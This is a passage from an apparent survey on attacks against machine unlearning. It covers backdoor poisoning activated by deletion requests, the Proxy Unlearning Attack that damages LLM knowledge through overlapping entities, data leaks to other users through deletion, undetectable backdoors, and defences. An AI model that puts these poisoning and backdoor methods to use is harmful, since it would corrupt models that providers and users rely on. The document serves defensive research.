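Whether this attack really ends with a clean deletion depends on how the poison entered the training data. Let $P$ be the clean originals and $P'$ the copies with the trigger. The attacker could add the copies to the data or put them in place of the originals:

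$$D_{\text{added}} = D \cup P' \qquad\qquad D_{\text{replaced}} = (D \setminus P) \cup P'$$

In both cases the attacker later asks the provider to unlearn $P$. If the copies were added alongside the originals, every submitted image is a training record and would pass an exact hash check. If the copies replaced the originals, no submitted image was used in training, and a provider with a list of hashes of its training records would refuse the whole request. A reviewer who saw only the images could not tell the two cases apart.

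In the second case, the stored image closest to each submission is the poisoned twin. Under the protocol in which the provider unlearns its own stored copy, the provider would unlearn the twin if the faint trigger is within the allowed distance. The attacker would then have requested the removal of the poison.

Zhao and colleagues object that the attack's forget set, which they describe as the clean counterparts of the poisoned images, is not restricted to records the attacker submitted for training. If their description is right, checking who contributed each record should lead to at least part of the request being refused. The check would exclude images that were never in the training data and images that someone else contributed.

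They reran the attack in two forms. The first kept the original rule and unlearned the clean counterparts, while the second unlearned only records that were used in training. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, including the model's accuracy on ordinary images. PUMA, an approximate unlearning method, estimates the influence of the deleted records and compensates by reweighting the remaining ones.

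| Provider's method | Forget set | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, two shards | Clean counterparts | 14.3% | 83.5% | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Retraining, two shards | Training records only | 15.8% | 76.7% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| PUMA | Clean counterparts | 22.8% | 47.4% | 88.0% | 81.6% |
| PUMA | Training records only | 21.3% | 52.3% | 88.8% | 79.4% |
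| Gradient ascent | Clean counterparts | 22.8% | 41.7% | 88.0% | 70.7% |
| Gradient ascent | Training records only | 21.3% | 39.5% | 88.8% | 72.2% |

Restricting the forget set to training records made little difference. Checking hashes would therefore force the attacker to change the request but would not stop the attack. But Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the training records in the second form were free of marks, so it may not be a clean deletion either.

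The results for sharded retraining fill part of the gap left by the original experiments, and they are the most worrying in the table. The success rate rose by more than 60 points, while accuracy barely moved. The results also suggest that at least some of the clean counterparts were in the training data, possibly as other people's contributions, unless the experiment departed from exact unlearning. Retraining without a record that was never in the data changes the model only through random variation between runs, which is unlikely to explain a rise from 14.3% to 83.5%.

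Under the approximate methods, the attack was much weaker than in the original paper, and gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 17 points, which a provider would notice. Zhao and colleagues compared this rival attack with their own under common settings, including a small forget set of 250 images. Their lower figures show that the attack's strength depends heavily on the set-up, but they don't refute the original results.

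### What an unmarked request costs the attacker

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues compares marked and unmarked deletions in the same model. They trained it on poison and camouflage, which gave an attack success rate of 12.7%, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn 250 images. The success rate rose to 87.9% when these were the marked camouflage images, but only to 36.8% when they were the clean images from which the camouflage was made. The attacker had planned for the deletion of camouflage, so an attack designed for clean deletions might do better. In this experiment, though, most of the increase depended on the mark, which an audit of the forget set might find.

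Some of the remaining effect may not depend much on which images are unlearned. In a model with poison but no camouflage, unlearning 250 random clean images raised the success rate by 23 points, from 60.7% to 83.6%, compared with 24 points for the clean sources of the camouflage. In a model without poison, random deletions raised the rate only from 3.9% to 7.3%. Gradient ascent on clean images thus seems to strengthen an existing backdoor, even when the images are chosen at random. If so, an honest person's deletion request could help an attacker who only planted the poison.

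In this type of attack, the poisoned images are near copies of the clean images submitted for deletion. A provider with an archive of its training data could search for near copies that the request leaves out and offer to unlearn them too. Someone who wants a photograph forgotten would normally want a slightly altered copy forgotten as well, and if the request is an attack, unlearning the copy would remove the poison. Neither Arazzi and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested such a search.

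An attacker could respond by withdrawing clean images that have no twins in the data. The results for random images suggest that the attack might lose little effectiveness under gradient ascent, but they come from a model whose backdoor was already strong. With retraining, the attacker would need clean images that suppress the backdoor during training without resembling the poison. The five-record example shows that such records can exist in principle, and the attack by Liu, Wang and colleagues suggests that an attacker with enough uploads can find them for a neural network, at least when the provider uses an approximate method.

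## Genuine requests chosen for their side effects

If ordinary deletions already do damage, an attacker can find the most damaging ones and request those, without planting anything in the training data. The most damaging of Huang and colleagues' random selections of ten genuine images would have worked well for such an attacker. In other attacks, the damage affects a subject that the requester never mentions, or people whose data stay in the training set.

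### How far ordinary deletions spread

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured side effects with no attacker involved. They made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each from Wikipedia passages on ten topics, and had Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) unlearn one set at a time. They compared each model's perplexity before and after unlearning on the forget set, other passages about the same topic, and passages about the other topics.

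Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity by an average factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on the same topic and 2.4 on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three unlearning methods, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the method. NPO raised perplexity by a factor of at most 1.65, even on the forget set. In a multiple-choice test of Llama after gradient ascent, accuracy similarly fell more on the forget set (9.3 percentage points) than on unrelated topics (2.9 points).

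Su and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the damage before any unlearning. For a forget set $f$ and another set of texts $e$, they predicted

$$\rho = \frac{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

where PPL is perplexity. The ratio is 0 if the other texts suffer no damage and 1 if they suffer as much as the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, one predictor explained 79% of the variation when Su and colleagues left out each of nine topics in turn, and 71% on a tenth topic that they had kept aside. The most useful inputs compared the two sets of texts, for instance by how far apart they were in meaning. Properties of either set alone predicted less, so an auditor who sees only the forget set lacks the more informative part of the evidence.

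### Overlapping representations

On average, damage fades as subjects become less related. An attacker looks for the exceptions, which Li, Zhu and colleagues trace to overlaps between the model's internal representations. At each layer, a language model represents an entity as a list of a few thousand numbers, which one can picture as a direction in a space with that many dimensions. The model represents far more entities than this space has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and some must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

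A single simplified layer shows why overlap matters. Suppose the layer multiplies the direction $h$ of an entity by a matrix $W$. To make the model worse at an entity $p$, the provider changes $W$ by $-c\,v\,h_p^\top$, where $v$ is the output to be weakened and $c$ is the strength of the change. If all directions have length 1, the outputs for $p$ and for another entity $t$ change by

$$\Delta_p = -c\,v \qquad\qquad \Delta_t = -c\,v\,(h_p \cdot h_t)$$

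If the two directions are at right angles, $h_p \cdot h_t$ is 0 and nothing happens to $t$. If the product is 0.3, the output for $t$ changes 30% as much as the output for $p$. The effects of several deletions add up. Deleting five entities at right angles to one another, each overlapping with $t$ by 0.3, would change $t$ 1.5 times as much as it changes any of the five. Real networks have many layers and are not this simple, but something similar seems to happen in them.

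### The Proxy Unlearning Attack

In the Proxy Unlearning Attack, which Li, Zhu and colleagues designed and tested, the requester wants to damage the model's knowledge of a target but asks the provider to remove other entities, called proxies, whose representations overlap with the target's. The service allows their removal, so the request is legitimate. The requester needs no access to the training data and submits no texts, so the attack works even against a service that accepts only names, a restriction that Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend. The provider removes the proxies, confirms that the model has forgotten them, and reports success.

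The attacker finds proxies by comparing internal activations, as described earlier. These activations all point in roughly the same direction, which makes even unrelated entities look alike. Li, Zhu and colleagues therefore first rescale them to remove what they have in common. They also exclude entities that overlap with almost everything, because removing those would damage the model generally.

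In the main experiments, the attacker could choose proxies from 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The targets came from three collections: CounterFact (general facts), UMLS (medical terms) and SBIC (demographic groups mentioned in social media posts). The models were again Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Li, Zhu and colleagues asked each model what an entity was, what category it belonged to and what it was associated with, and a larger language model scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. They used only entities for which the original model scored at least 0.5 on all three questions.

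Averaged over both models, the three collections and two unlearning methods (gradient ascent and NPO), the attack lowered the score on the target by 0.331 and the score on unrelated entities by 0.082. When the requester named the same number of random entities instead of chosen proxies, the score on the target fell by 0.052. The largest drop was on demographic groups, where gradient ascent lowered Llama's score from 0.850 to 0.281. Llama's score fell by 0.33 to 0.57 depending on the setting, and Qwen's fell less, by 0.15 to 0.36.

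In eight of the twelve settings, the target lost more than the proxies did. The simple layer may explain why, since each target had several proxies. The comparison with random entities is less conclusive than it looks because, as Li, Zhu and colleagues point out, the two kinds of request matched in size but not in how thoroughly the model forgot the named entities. If the model forgot the random ones less thoroughly, that would explain part of the difference.

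The damage is easy to miss because the model usually still answers fluently. After one attack, it described Australia as a 2008 science fiction film and death as a video game. It also agreed to present Nintendo as a medical technology company, which the original model had refused to do. These are selected answers from single runs, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

A provider that stops unlearning early protects the targets only by leaving the requested deletion unfinished. In a separate test on demographic groups, one pass of gradient ascent over the forget set lowered Llama's score by 0.066 on the targets and 0.033 on the proxies. After eight passes, the drops were 0.855 and 0.800.

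### Who could carry it out

An attacker who cannot see inside the model can use a related one to choose proxies. Li, Zhu and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen with proxies chosen on a 3-billion-parameter version, and the score on the targets fell by 0.090 to 0.168. Proxies chosen on a 14-billion-parameter version did more damage and sometimes outperformed those chosen on the attacked model. All three models belong to the same family, however, and a closed commercial model may have no related public model.

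The harder requirement for an attacker is probably having the right to request the removal. Li, Zhu and colleagues found proxies for 63 of the demographic groups and 273 of the medical terms in their smallest pool of removable entities, which had 10,000 names. With 100,000 names, the numbers rose to 86 and 1,069. But under the GDPR a person can request the erasure only of data about themselves. If a provider enforced this, most people could submit only one name, which would overlap with the intended target only by luck. A firm that files requests for thousands of clients would have more names to choose from.

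Short requests also do less harm, at least on Llama, whose score on demographic groups fell by 0.117 with one proxy and by 0.417 with sixteen. On Qwen, the number of proxies hardly mattered, and the drop stayed between 0.117 and 0.133 with eight or more proxies.

### What a reviewer would see

Li, Zhu and colleagues compared 10,078 linked pairs of proxies and targets on three measures, each running from 0 to 1. The average overlap in wording was 0.072, so a reviewer would rarely notice that the names were similar. Similarity in meaning, measured with a separate language model, was a moderate 0.657, and the overlap inside the attacked model was 0.991.

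The contrast is a little exaggerated. Every linked pair had to reach the threshold of 0.9, so the last average was bound to be high. In 30 pairs examined more closely, the overlap was almost 1 for the names alone but only 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated entities. It is also hard to say how many proxies a check on meaning would catch, because Li, Zhu and colleagues do not report similarity in meaning for unlinked pairs. In CounterFact, the overlap in wording was 0.263, so some of those proxies may look related to their targets.

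The request does not contain the target at all, which is a bigger problem for a forget-set audit than low similarity. The reviewer sees a list of names that the requester is entitled to have removed, and would have to compare each one with everything the provider wants to keep. Even Su and colleagues' predictor, which finds ordinary damage fairly well from the texts, must be given the other texts to compare them with.

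### A protected list and a repair

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a defence in which the provider makes this comparison inside the model. The provider keeps a list of entities to protect. When a request arrives, the provider measures how much the requested entities overlap with those on the list, and marks any protected entity that overlaps as at risk, regardless of the requester's intent. It then carries out the unlearning as usual and repairs the at-risk entities afterwards.

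The repair is difficult because the same overlap that spread the damage also spreads the cure. If the provider simply retrains the model on the target, the model tends to remember the proxies too. The repair therefore minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\lambda_V L_V + \lambda_R L_R - \lambda_U L_U + \lambda_{\text{dec}} L_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $L_V$, $L_R$ and $L_U$ are the losses on the entities at risk, unrelated entities and the requested entities, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The minus sign keeps the model bad at what it was asked to forget. The last term, $L_{\text{dec}}$, penalises overlap between the requested entities and those at risk.

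The provider also corrects the direction of each training step. Let $g_V$ and $g_U$ be the gradients of $L_V$ and $L_U$. If they point partly the same way, a step that restores the entities at risk would also restore the requested ones, so the provider removes the shared part:

$$g_V - \max\!\left(0, \frac{g_V \cdot g_U}{\lVert g_U \rVert^2}\right) g_U$$

The table shows the scores with NPO. "Target" is the entity the attacker wanted to damage, and "requested" refers to the proxies.

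| Model | Collection | Target: original | Target: attacked | Target: repaired | Requested: original | Requested: unlearned | Requested: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CounterFact | 0.842 | 0.485 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.294 | 0.585 |
| Llama | UMLS | 0.830 | 0.442 | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.463 | 0.620 |
| Llama | SBIC | 0.850 | 0.314 | 0.751 | 0.787 | 0.367 | 0.460 |
| Qwen | CounterFact | 0.840 | 0.685 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.668 | 0.617 |
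| Qwen | UMLS | 0.925 | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.650 |
| Qwen | SBIC | 0.899 | 0.626 | 0.828 | 0.817 | 0.618 | 0.693 |

Across both unlearning methods, the repair recovered about 85% of the target's lost score on Llama and about two thirds on Qwen, but it also restored some of the deleted knowledge. In the worst case, Llama on CounterFact, the score on the requested entities rose by 0.291, which undid more than half of the deletion. On Qwen it rose by at most 0.075, but there was less deletion to undo, because scores on the requested entities were still between 0.62 and 0.72 after unlearning.

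A person who asked for her own data to be removed could reasonably object to such a repair. The model ends up with more information about her than it would have had without the defence, because her name happens to overlap with an entry on the provider's list.

### How much the detection proves

Li, Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, in which the provider tested the model's answers after unlearning and repaired any protected entity whose score had clearly dropped. With one question per entity, this test missed 24.6% to 35.2% of the targets that the overlap measure marked as at risk, depending on the collection. With three questions per entity, and a drop on any one being enough, it missed 4.9% to 18.4%.

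These percentages do not show how much damage the test missed, because an entity at risk may not have been damaged. In that case, the output test was right and the overlap measure gave a false alarm. Li, Zhu and colleagues say they do not treat overlap as proof of damage. The comparison of the two repairs is more informative. On medical terms and general facts, the repair based on output tests restored the targets slightly better but brought back much more of the deleted knowledge. On CounterFact, it raised the score on the requested entities from 0.294 to 0.745, while the repair based on overlap raised it to 0.585.

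The overlap measure's success at detection largely results from the experiment's design. The attacker and the provider used the same measure with the same threshold, and the provider's protected list was the whole collection from which the targets came. As the paper acknowledges, the measure was therefore certain to mark every attacked target as at risk.

An attacker who knew about the defence could choose proxies that fall just short of the threshold or a target that is not on the list. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested neither, so it is unclear how much these choices would reduce the damage. They also don't report how often honest requests would cause false alarms, in which the provider marks entities that were in no danger. In this design, the provider would still accept the request after a false alarm, but would make a repair that can weaken an honest person's deletion.

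### Choosing which records to withdraw

In image classifiers and other smaller models, an attacker can choose individual training records in the same spirit. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, study an attacker who cannot alter any training record and only decides which ones to have deleted. If $D_t$ is the set of records that the attacker can withdraw, the attacker looks for

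$$\min_{D_f \subset D_t} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(U(f_0, D_f, D_r)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the updated model is from what the attacker wants. There are usually too many subsets to try them all, so Zhao, Qian and colleagues make the search manageable by temporarily treating each record as partly deleted.

One of their examples, which doesn't require searching for particular records to delete, uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States. They treated white defendants as the minority group and deleted members of that group at random. This widened the gap in how the model treated black and white defendants, on two common measures of fairness. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of the records. The same effect would occur without an attacker if many honest people from one group each withdrew their own data.

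Zhao, Qian and colleagues also prove a limit on what a deletion can do. If $\theta_D$ are the best parameters for a dataset $D$ of $N$ records, then

$$\lVert \theta_D - \theta_{D \setminus D_f} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2L}{M} \cdot \frac{|D_f|}{N}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change and $M$ measures how sharply it curves around its minimum. The furthest the model can move is proportional to the share of the data that the provider deletes, so a cap on the size of requests also caps the harm. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

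Their second attack targets requests that arrive one after another. The attacker owns no training data and tampers with other people's requests, for example by changing a request to delete a record into one that slightly alters it. The tampered requests are not genuine, so a provider that can confirm what each user sent should be able to stop the attack.

*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes DDPA, an attack that gives the attacker more freedom to choose the goal. It is partly a poisoning attack, because the attacker first plants groups of records, each of which pulls the model's parameters in a different direction. The attacker can later reduce a group's pull by deleting records from it. In two dimensions, an attacker with three groups pulling at equal angles can move the model in any direction by deleting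 the right proportion of records from one or two of them.

The attacker can therefore choose a target long after training. The same planted records can serve many different aims, which makes the forget set even less informative. However, the attacker must know the model's parameters at the time of the request. The attacker can also steer a large network in only some of its dimensions, because there are far more dimensions than groups the attacker could plant.

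### Deletions that expose other people's data

A deletion can also do harm when the updated model works perfectly. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deletion can reveal the data of people who didn't request one, even if the provider retrains the model from scratch.

Their simplest example is the median. Suppose five people contribute the numbers 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, one each, and the provider publishes the middle one, 30. The person who contributed 50 then asks for its deletion. For an even count, the provider publishes the lower of the two middle numbers, so it now publishes 20. The requester has learned someone else's number, which the first answer did not reveal.

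The forget set contains only the number 50, which is genuine and belongs to the requester. If the requester had also contributed the 20, the same deletion would have revealed nothing about anyone else. An auditor who sees only the 50 cannot tell the two cases apart, so the example also supports the third premise of the argument against forget-set audits.

Cohen and colleagues found a similar leak in k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. The attacker owns some of the data points and sees the centre of each cluster after every deletion. Deleting a point can shift the boundary between two clusters so that somebody else's point moves across. If a cluster of $m$ points had its centre at $c$, and loses one point so that the centre moves to $c'$, the lost point was

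$$m\,c - (m-1)\,c'$$

For example, if the centre of five points moves from 10 to 8 when one is lost, the lost point was $5 \times 10 - 4 \times 8 = 18$. The attacker can usually work out $m$ from how the centres move, because $m$ has to be a whole number. In simulations with points on a line, the attacker identified other people's points several times during the deletions.

### A theorem about perfect retraining

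The exact median reveals one person's number before anyone deletes anything, so one could blame the median for the leak. Cohen and colleagues answer this objection with a task that is differentially private when nothing is deleted. This means that any two datasets that differ in one record produce any given result with nearly the same probability, so a single result reveals little about any one person. They prove that, for some such task, perfect retraining lets an attacker with very few records reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting those records one by one.

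The proof starts with a secret set of people and $n$ fixed questions of the form "How many of them belong to this group?" Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin had shown earlier that approximate answers to all $n$ questions are enough to identify almost everyone in the set. The task is to answer just one batch of $t$ questions. If $t$ is small compared with $n$, the provider can add enough noise to protect everyone.

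The dataset also contains marker records, and their number determines which batch the provider has to answer. The attacker owns the markers. Each time the attacker has deleted $3k$ of them, where $k$ is a margin that allows the provider to count the markers only roughly, the retrained system has to answer the next batch. By the end, the attacker has seen the answers to all the questions and has used

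$$3k \cdot \frac{n}{t}$$

markers. If a batch contains a hundredth of the questions, this comes to $300k$ markers, whether there are a million questions or a billion. The full theorem lets the batches shrink slowly as a share of $n$, so the number of markers grows with the dataset, but as slowly as one likes.

The theorem shows that a definition of unlearning cannot guarantee the privacy of the remaining data if perfect retraining satisfies that definition, and perfect retraining satisfies most definitions. It does not show that ordinary models leak this much, because nobody would build a service around this task. Quan and Montana describe the theorem as a "general information-theoretic warning". Their own attack on federated unlearning is more concrete, but it exposes the person who requested the deletion, not the people whose data remains.

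### Protecting the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that covers only the people who stay. Let $A(D)$ be the first published result and $A(D, y_1, \dots, y_i)$ the result after the deletion of $y_1$ to $y_i$. In its simplest form, the definition requires a procedure $\mathrm{Sim}$, called a simulator, such that for any deletions $y_1, \dots, y_j$, up to some fixed number,

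$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(A(D), y_1, \dots, y_j\big) \approx \big(A(D),\, A(D, y_1),\, \dots,\, A(D, y_1, \dots, y_j)\big)$$

The simulator is given only the first result and the deleted records. If it can imitate all the later results, they contain no further information about anyone else. Stronger versions let an attacker choose each deletion after seeing the previous results, and a weaker one allows a specified amount of leakage.

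A sum satisfies the definition. If the provider publishes a total and someone deletes the number 7, anyone who knows the old total and the deleted number can work out the new total by subtracting. The exact median fails because nobody could have predicted the new median, 20, from just the old median, 30, and the deleted number, 50.

The definition does not guarantee that anything is deleted, so a provider would also need a guarantee of deletion. A provider that published the median once and ignored every later request would satisfy the definition, since there would be no later results to learn from. The definition also does not cover what the first result reveals or what a deletion reveals about the deleted record.

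For some tasks, both are possible. The provider calculates the sums the task needs, adds noise to them once, and then subtracts records as people delete them. This gives an approximate median that protects everyone who stays, and the noise does not have to grow with the number of deletions. The method Cao and Yang proposed when they introduced machine unlearning also uses such sums, so it can be adapted the same way. Cohen and colleagues offer no such construction for neural networks.

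## Checking the updated model and limiting what a request can change

If a provider cannot tell from a forget set what an update will do, it can run the update on a copy of the model and test the copy for damage before release. It can do this without recognising a malicious request. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that checks made before unlearning must be tailored to particular attacks, while monitoring the model during the update or restoring it afterwards can work against both altered records and earlier poisoning. However, a trial run finds only the kinds of damage that the provider thinks to test for.

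### Testing a copy before release

A general collapse, like the one Huang and colleagues caused with ten altered images, is the easiest damage to find, while damage to a single class is harder to see in an overall score. Hu and colleagues, whose attacker moves images towards the model's decision boundary, consider test accuracy the most feasible indicator for a company that runs a model for someone else. The table shows the test accuracy such a company would have seen. The last two columns show how many of the attacked class's test images the model still recognised, out of those it recognised at the start. They come from separate runs in which the attacker also steered the errors towards a chosen class.

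| Images unlearned | Overall accuracy, honest request | Overall accuracy, altered request | Class still recognised, honest request | Class still recognised, altered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 400 aeroplanes | 79.3% | 73.5% | 817 of 878 | 509 of 878 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 aeroplanes | 78.7% | 66.4% | 708 of 878 | 26 of 878 |
| CIFAR-100, 40 apples | 51.1% | 50.7% | 70 of 71 | 57 of 71 |
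| CIFAR-100, 200 apples | 49.7% | 49.1% | 54 of 71 | 2 of 71 |

On CIFAR-10, each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a model that stops recognising one class scores noticeably lower overall. On CIFAR-100, the model recognised almost no apples after unlearning 200 altered images, yet its overall accuracy was only 0.6 points lower than after an honest request. With 10,000 test images, a score near 50% has a standard error of half a point, so a provider could easily overlook the difference. Testing accuracy on apples separately would have revealed the damage.

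Honest requests complicate such tests because they also make the model worse at recognising the class they come from. After unlearning 200 genuine apple pictures, the model no longer recognised 17 of the 71 apple pictures it had recognised before. The provider therefore needs a comparison, such as a second trial that unlearns the same number of other apple pictures. It also has to expect false alarms. If each of 100 class tests wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, an honest request raises one false alarm on average.

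*Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes malicious requests that distort a model's confidence in its answers while preserving the predicted labels. An accuracy test would miss the distortion. A calibration test, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, could find it if the test included the affected inputs.

Language models have no fixed list of classes to check. Li, Zhu and colleagues supplement their protected list with a pool of unrelated entities to monitor general performance, but this misses damage to a subject in neither group. It also misses a common word that an update has tied to forgetting, unless the test questions contain that word.

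The provider should keep its test questions and scores private, because reporting them would give an attacker the kind of feedback that Huang and colleagues' loss-only attacker relied on.

If a trial fails, the provider must still decide what to do with the request. The GDPR's right to erasure has no exception for damage to a model, so the provider may have to delete the records another way, such as by retraining or by unlearning its own copy of them. Liu and colleagues list rolling back the model as a remedy, but the earlier version still contains whatever the requester wanted removed. Jasiorski and colleagues propose "healing", which uses substitute examples to protect a model against adversarial unlearning. In the five-record example, two new records labelled B, closer to the query than the poison, would restore the correct vote. However, the provider would have to know where to put them,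 and substitutes that closely resemble the deleted records could bring back what the requester wanted forgotten.

### Looking for a backdoor after the deletion

Accuracy tests can miss a backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed as Zhang and colleagues deleted the camouflage in the white-square attack from *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, even though the deletion activated the backdoor.

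In a marked camouflage attack, the submitted records carry the trigger or something close to it, so the provider can test the updated model on them after the trial deletion. If the request was honest, the model should still classify most of them correctly, and its errors should fall into several classes. If it now labels pictures of many different objects as aeroplanes, the deletion has probably activated a backdoor. This check is inferred from the attack's design and would need testing. It would not work against an attack that ends with a clean deletion, because the records submitted for that deletion contain no trigger.

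Without such inputs, the provider needs to scan the model for the trigger. It has to do this after the update, because these scans miss a backdoor that is still dormant.

A scan after each request may still come too late or too early. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on only one input in twenty when half the camouflage was gone, so a scan would probably have found nothing up to that point. Repeated scanning also takes a lot of computation. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for every class, and Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs per model because each search starts from a random pattern. For a model with 100 classes, that would mean 500 searches after every request. Zhang and colleagues suggest screening the submitted records first and scanning the updated model only if the records look suspicious, but then the model would not be scanned if the forget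 set passed the screening.

*Expose Before You Defend* (2024) describes a way to expose a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The defender makes the model unlearn a few clean images, so that it forgets general features such as what a cat or a dog looks like. A backdoor survives and comes to dominate, so the model gives the attacker's label for any input. This is consistent with the finding by Zhao, Li and colleagues that gradient ascent on random clean images strengthened an existing backdoor. A provider could apply the method to a disposable copy of the updated model.

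Finding a backdoor does not guarantee that the provider can remove it, as I-BAU's partial success against the attack by Arazzi and colleagues showed.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors defeat every practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as a slightly different loan amount, gets the loan approved.

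The first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes the output if there is one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, so people who can only query the model can't detect the backdoor.

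The second construction also hides the backdoor from people who can inspect the model. It applies to certain simple networks whose training begins by drawing random numbers. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that only appears to be the correct one, then follows the training procedure faithfully. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with the training data and a complete description of the model.

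In both cases, the attacker trains the model or controls the randomness used in training. A person who submits data and deletion requests does neither, since the provider runs the training and can draw its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues write that attempts to plant such backdoors by data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces. Their theorem therefore does not show that a malicious requester can hide a backdoor from every test.

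Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result in the other direction. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data, the model has learned from labelled examples to distinguish inputs with the trigger from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. For instance, if the backdoor fires on 95% of inputs with the trigger and on 2% of others, the defender's version of the rule is wrong at most 5% of the time.

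Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. With a much more complex secret, both stayed at chance.

This argument assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs with the trigger. A provider without them has to find some, which in practice means deliberately trying to make the model fail or investigating an attack that has already happened. The proof covers only reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists, and it excludes attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves.

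### Linking requests over time

Comparing each update only with the model it replaces can hide gradual damage. If a provider tolerates a drop of half a percentage point per request, twenty requests can lower accuracy by ten points. The provider can avoid this by comparing every trial update with the same fully tested release.

A series of requests can also make camouflage easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues repeated their uncertainty check, which looks for records with uncertain predictions, as the deletions went on. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC rose from 0.92 at the start to 0.96 when 60% of the camouflage was gone. The attack success rate was still below 8%, so the provider could have intervened in time. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.91 at the same stage, but the attack already worked 30% of the time. Presumably the model's predictions on the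 remaining camouflage become less certain as the poison gains influence.

A provider that knows who contributed which records has a stronger defense. It could respond to any withdrawal by retraining without any of that person's records. This would defeat a camouflage attack, which depends on the poison staying in the training data. The provider would get the model it would have built if that person had never contributed, so neither the poison nor the camouflage would have any effect. Article 17 of the GDPR does not oblige a provider to keep training on the person's remaining records. However, the provider would lose useful data from honest contributors who wanted to withdraw only one picture.

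An attacker with several accounts can get around a rule that users must withdraw all their data at once. If one account uploads the poison and another the camouflage, withdrawing everything from the second leaves the poison in place. Limits on deletions per account have the same weakness. If the limit is ten, an attacker who wants to delete 100 records can use ten accounts.

The provider can instead collect requests from many users and run one trial on the whole batch. This saves work and tests an attacker's separate requests together. The GDPR's one-month deadline leaves some time to collect requests, as long as this causes no undue delay.

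If the batch fails the trial, the provider still has to find out which requests caused the damage. Splitting the batch in half and testing each half may not identify them. In the CIFAR-10 example, deleting half the camouflage hardly activated the backdoor, so both halves of a harmful batch could look harmless.

Linking requests is harder in federated learning. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants can join or leave at any time and that the server never sees the raw data. It warns that a participant may delete data from particular classes to weaken the model. It also recommends keeping authentication and consistency checks active during unlearning, because attackers may use that phase to inject poisoned updates or resend old ones.

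### A limit from differential privacy

Some training methods limit the effect of deletions whoever requests them. A training algorithm $A$ has pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

Deleting $k$ records amounts to $k$ such steps, and the factors multiply. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) calls this property group privacy and uses it to limit poisoning attacks with several records. For a provider that retrains exactly without a forget set of $k$ records, it gives

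$$\Pr[A(D \setminus D_f) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D) \in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten deletions can multiply the probability of getting a model with some harmful property, such as a working backdoor, by at most 2.7, and 100 deletions by at most 22,000. If the original training had one chance in a million of producing such a model, the limits are 2.7 in a million after ten deletions and about 2.2% after 100. If it had one chance in a thousand, the limit for 100 deletions exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

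The limit is based on the number of records deleted, so splitting the deletions among many accounts doesn't weaken it. It holds even if the attacker chooses the records after studying the released model, as long as each retraining uses fresh random numbers. By contrast, *Forget Unlearning* (2022) warns that unlearning definitions that assume requests are independent of the model can't be trusted when requests depend on it.

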